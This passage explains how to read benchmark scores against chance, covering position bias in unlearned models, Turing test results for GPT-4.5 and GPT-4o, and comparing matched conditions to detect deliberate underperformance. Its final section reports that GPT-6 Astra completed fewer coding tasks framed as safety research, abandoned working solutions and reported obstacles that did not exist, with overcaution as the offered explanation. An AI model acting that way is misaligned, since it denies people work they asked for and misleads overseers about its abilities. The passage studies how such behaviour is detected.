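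Choosing "I don't know" isn't reliable evidence of ignorance either. *Unlearners Can Lie* tested models unlearned with NPO and similar methods, which train a model to make unwanted answers less probable. When "I don't know" was always the fifth option, these models chose it very often, but they did the same when the fifth option was "I like the weather in California". After the researchers shuffled the positions, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7% of the time, close to the 20% expected from random choice among five options. The models had mostly been choosing "I don't know" because it came last. The same position bias may explain why the NPO model in Reisizadeh and colleagues' experiment chose a similar fifth option more than 90% of the time.

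Another method trained models to reply "I don't know" to questions about the unwanted material. These models often refused to answer open questions but scored high on the multiple-choice versions, so they still had much of the knowledge.

### When judges pick the machine as the human

The direction of a score and its distance from chance also mean different things in the *Turing test*, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the three-party version, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, then says which is the person. If the judge can't tell them apart, they should pick the machine half the time.

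In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this test with students and online workers, who had five minutes for each pair of conversations. When GPT-4.5 was prompted to act like an introverted young person who used slang, judges picked it as the human in 185 of 254 games, or 73%. They picked GPT-4o, which had no persona, in 27 of 125 games, or about 21%. They picked GPT-4.5 without the persona about 35% of the time, so the prompt accounts for much of the difference between the first two results.

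The 73% and the 21% are both more than six standard errors from 50%, so in both cases the judges were responding to real differences between the person and the machine. They interpreted those differences correctly with GPT-4o but backwards with GPT-4.5. If they had reversed all their verdicts on GPT-4.5, they would have found the human 73% of the time. Expressed as d-prime, the separation is about 0.9 for GPT-4.5 and 1.1 for GPT-4o, so the judges' verdicts separated people from machines almost as well with GPT-4.5 as with GPT-4o.

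Jones and Bergen conclude that GPT-4.5 passed because judges could not reliably identify the human. This conclusion is right if passing means convincing judges that the machine is human, and by that standard GPT-4.5's 73% is a stronger result than 50%. But they also describe the test as one of indistinguishability, and a machine that judges can't distinguish from a person should score close to 50%.

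An average near 50% can also be misleading. The overall rate at which Llama-3.1-405B with the persona was picked was 56%, but students picked it 45% of the time and online workers 65%. Only the online workers' verdicts were clearly different from guessing.

### Open tasks leave no room below chance

The below-chance method works only when the chance rate is well above zero. When a model has to write a program or carry out a research task, random output almost never succeeds, so a model that fails on purpose can't score noticeably lower than one that is guessing. For these tasks, a tester has to compare the model's results under different conditions instead.

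OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra's results on matched tasks in its November 2026 report on the model. Staff using the model for safety research had noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. As quoted by thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI found that the model completed about 10% of the graded items when coding tasks were presented as safety research, compared with about 16% when matched tasks were presented as research on improving AI capabilities. Without the comparison, the 10% could have just meant that the tasks were hard.

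The comparison is informative because the technical content was the same. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI changed only things like names, comments and documentation in the code. Open refusals explain little of the gap, which was still 5 points without them. The gap shrank to 0.75 points when OpenAI also excluded every run in which the model's recorded reasoning contained an ethical concern. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was trying to hide its abilities and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation.

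A comparison like this can only detect underperformance that differs between the conditions. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had almost no gap between them, which is evidence that it treated the two kinds of task alike. But a model that held back equally on both would have no gap either, and its low scores would look like a lack of ability.
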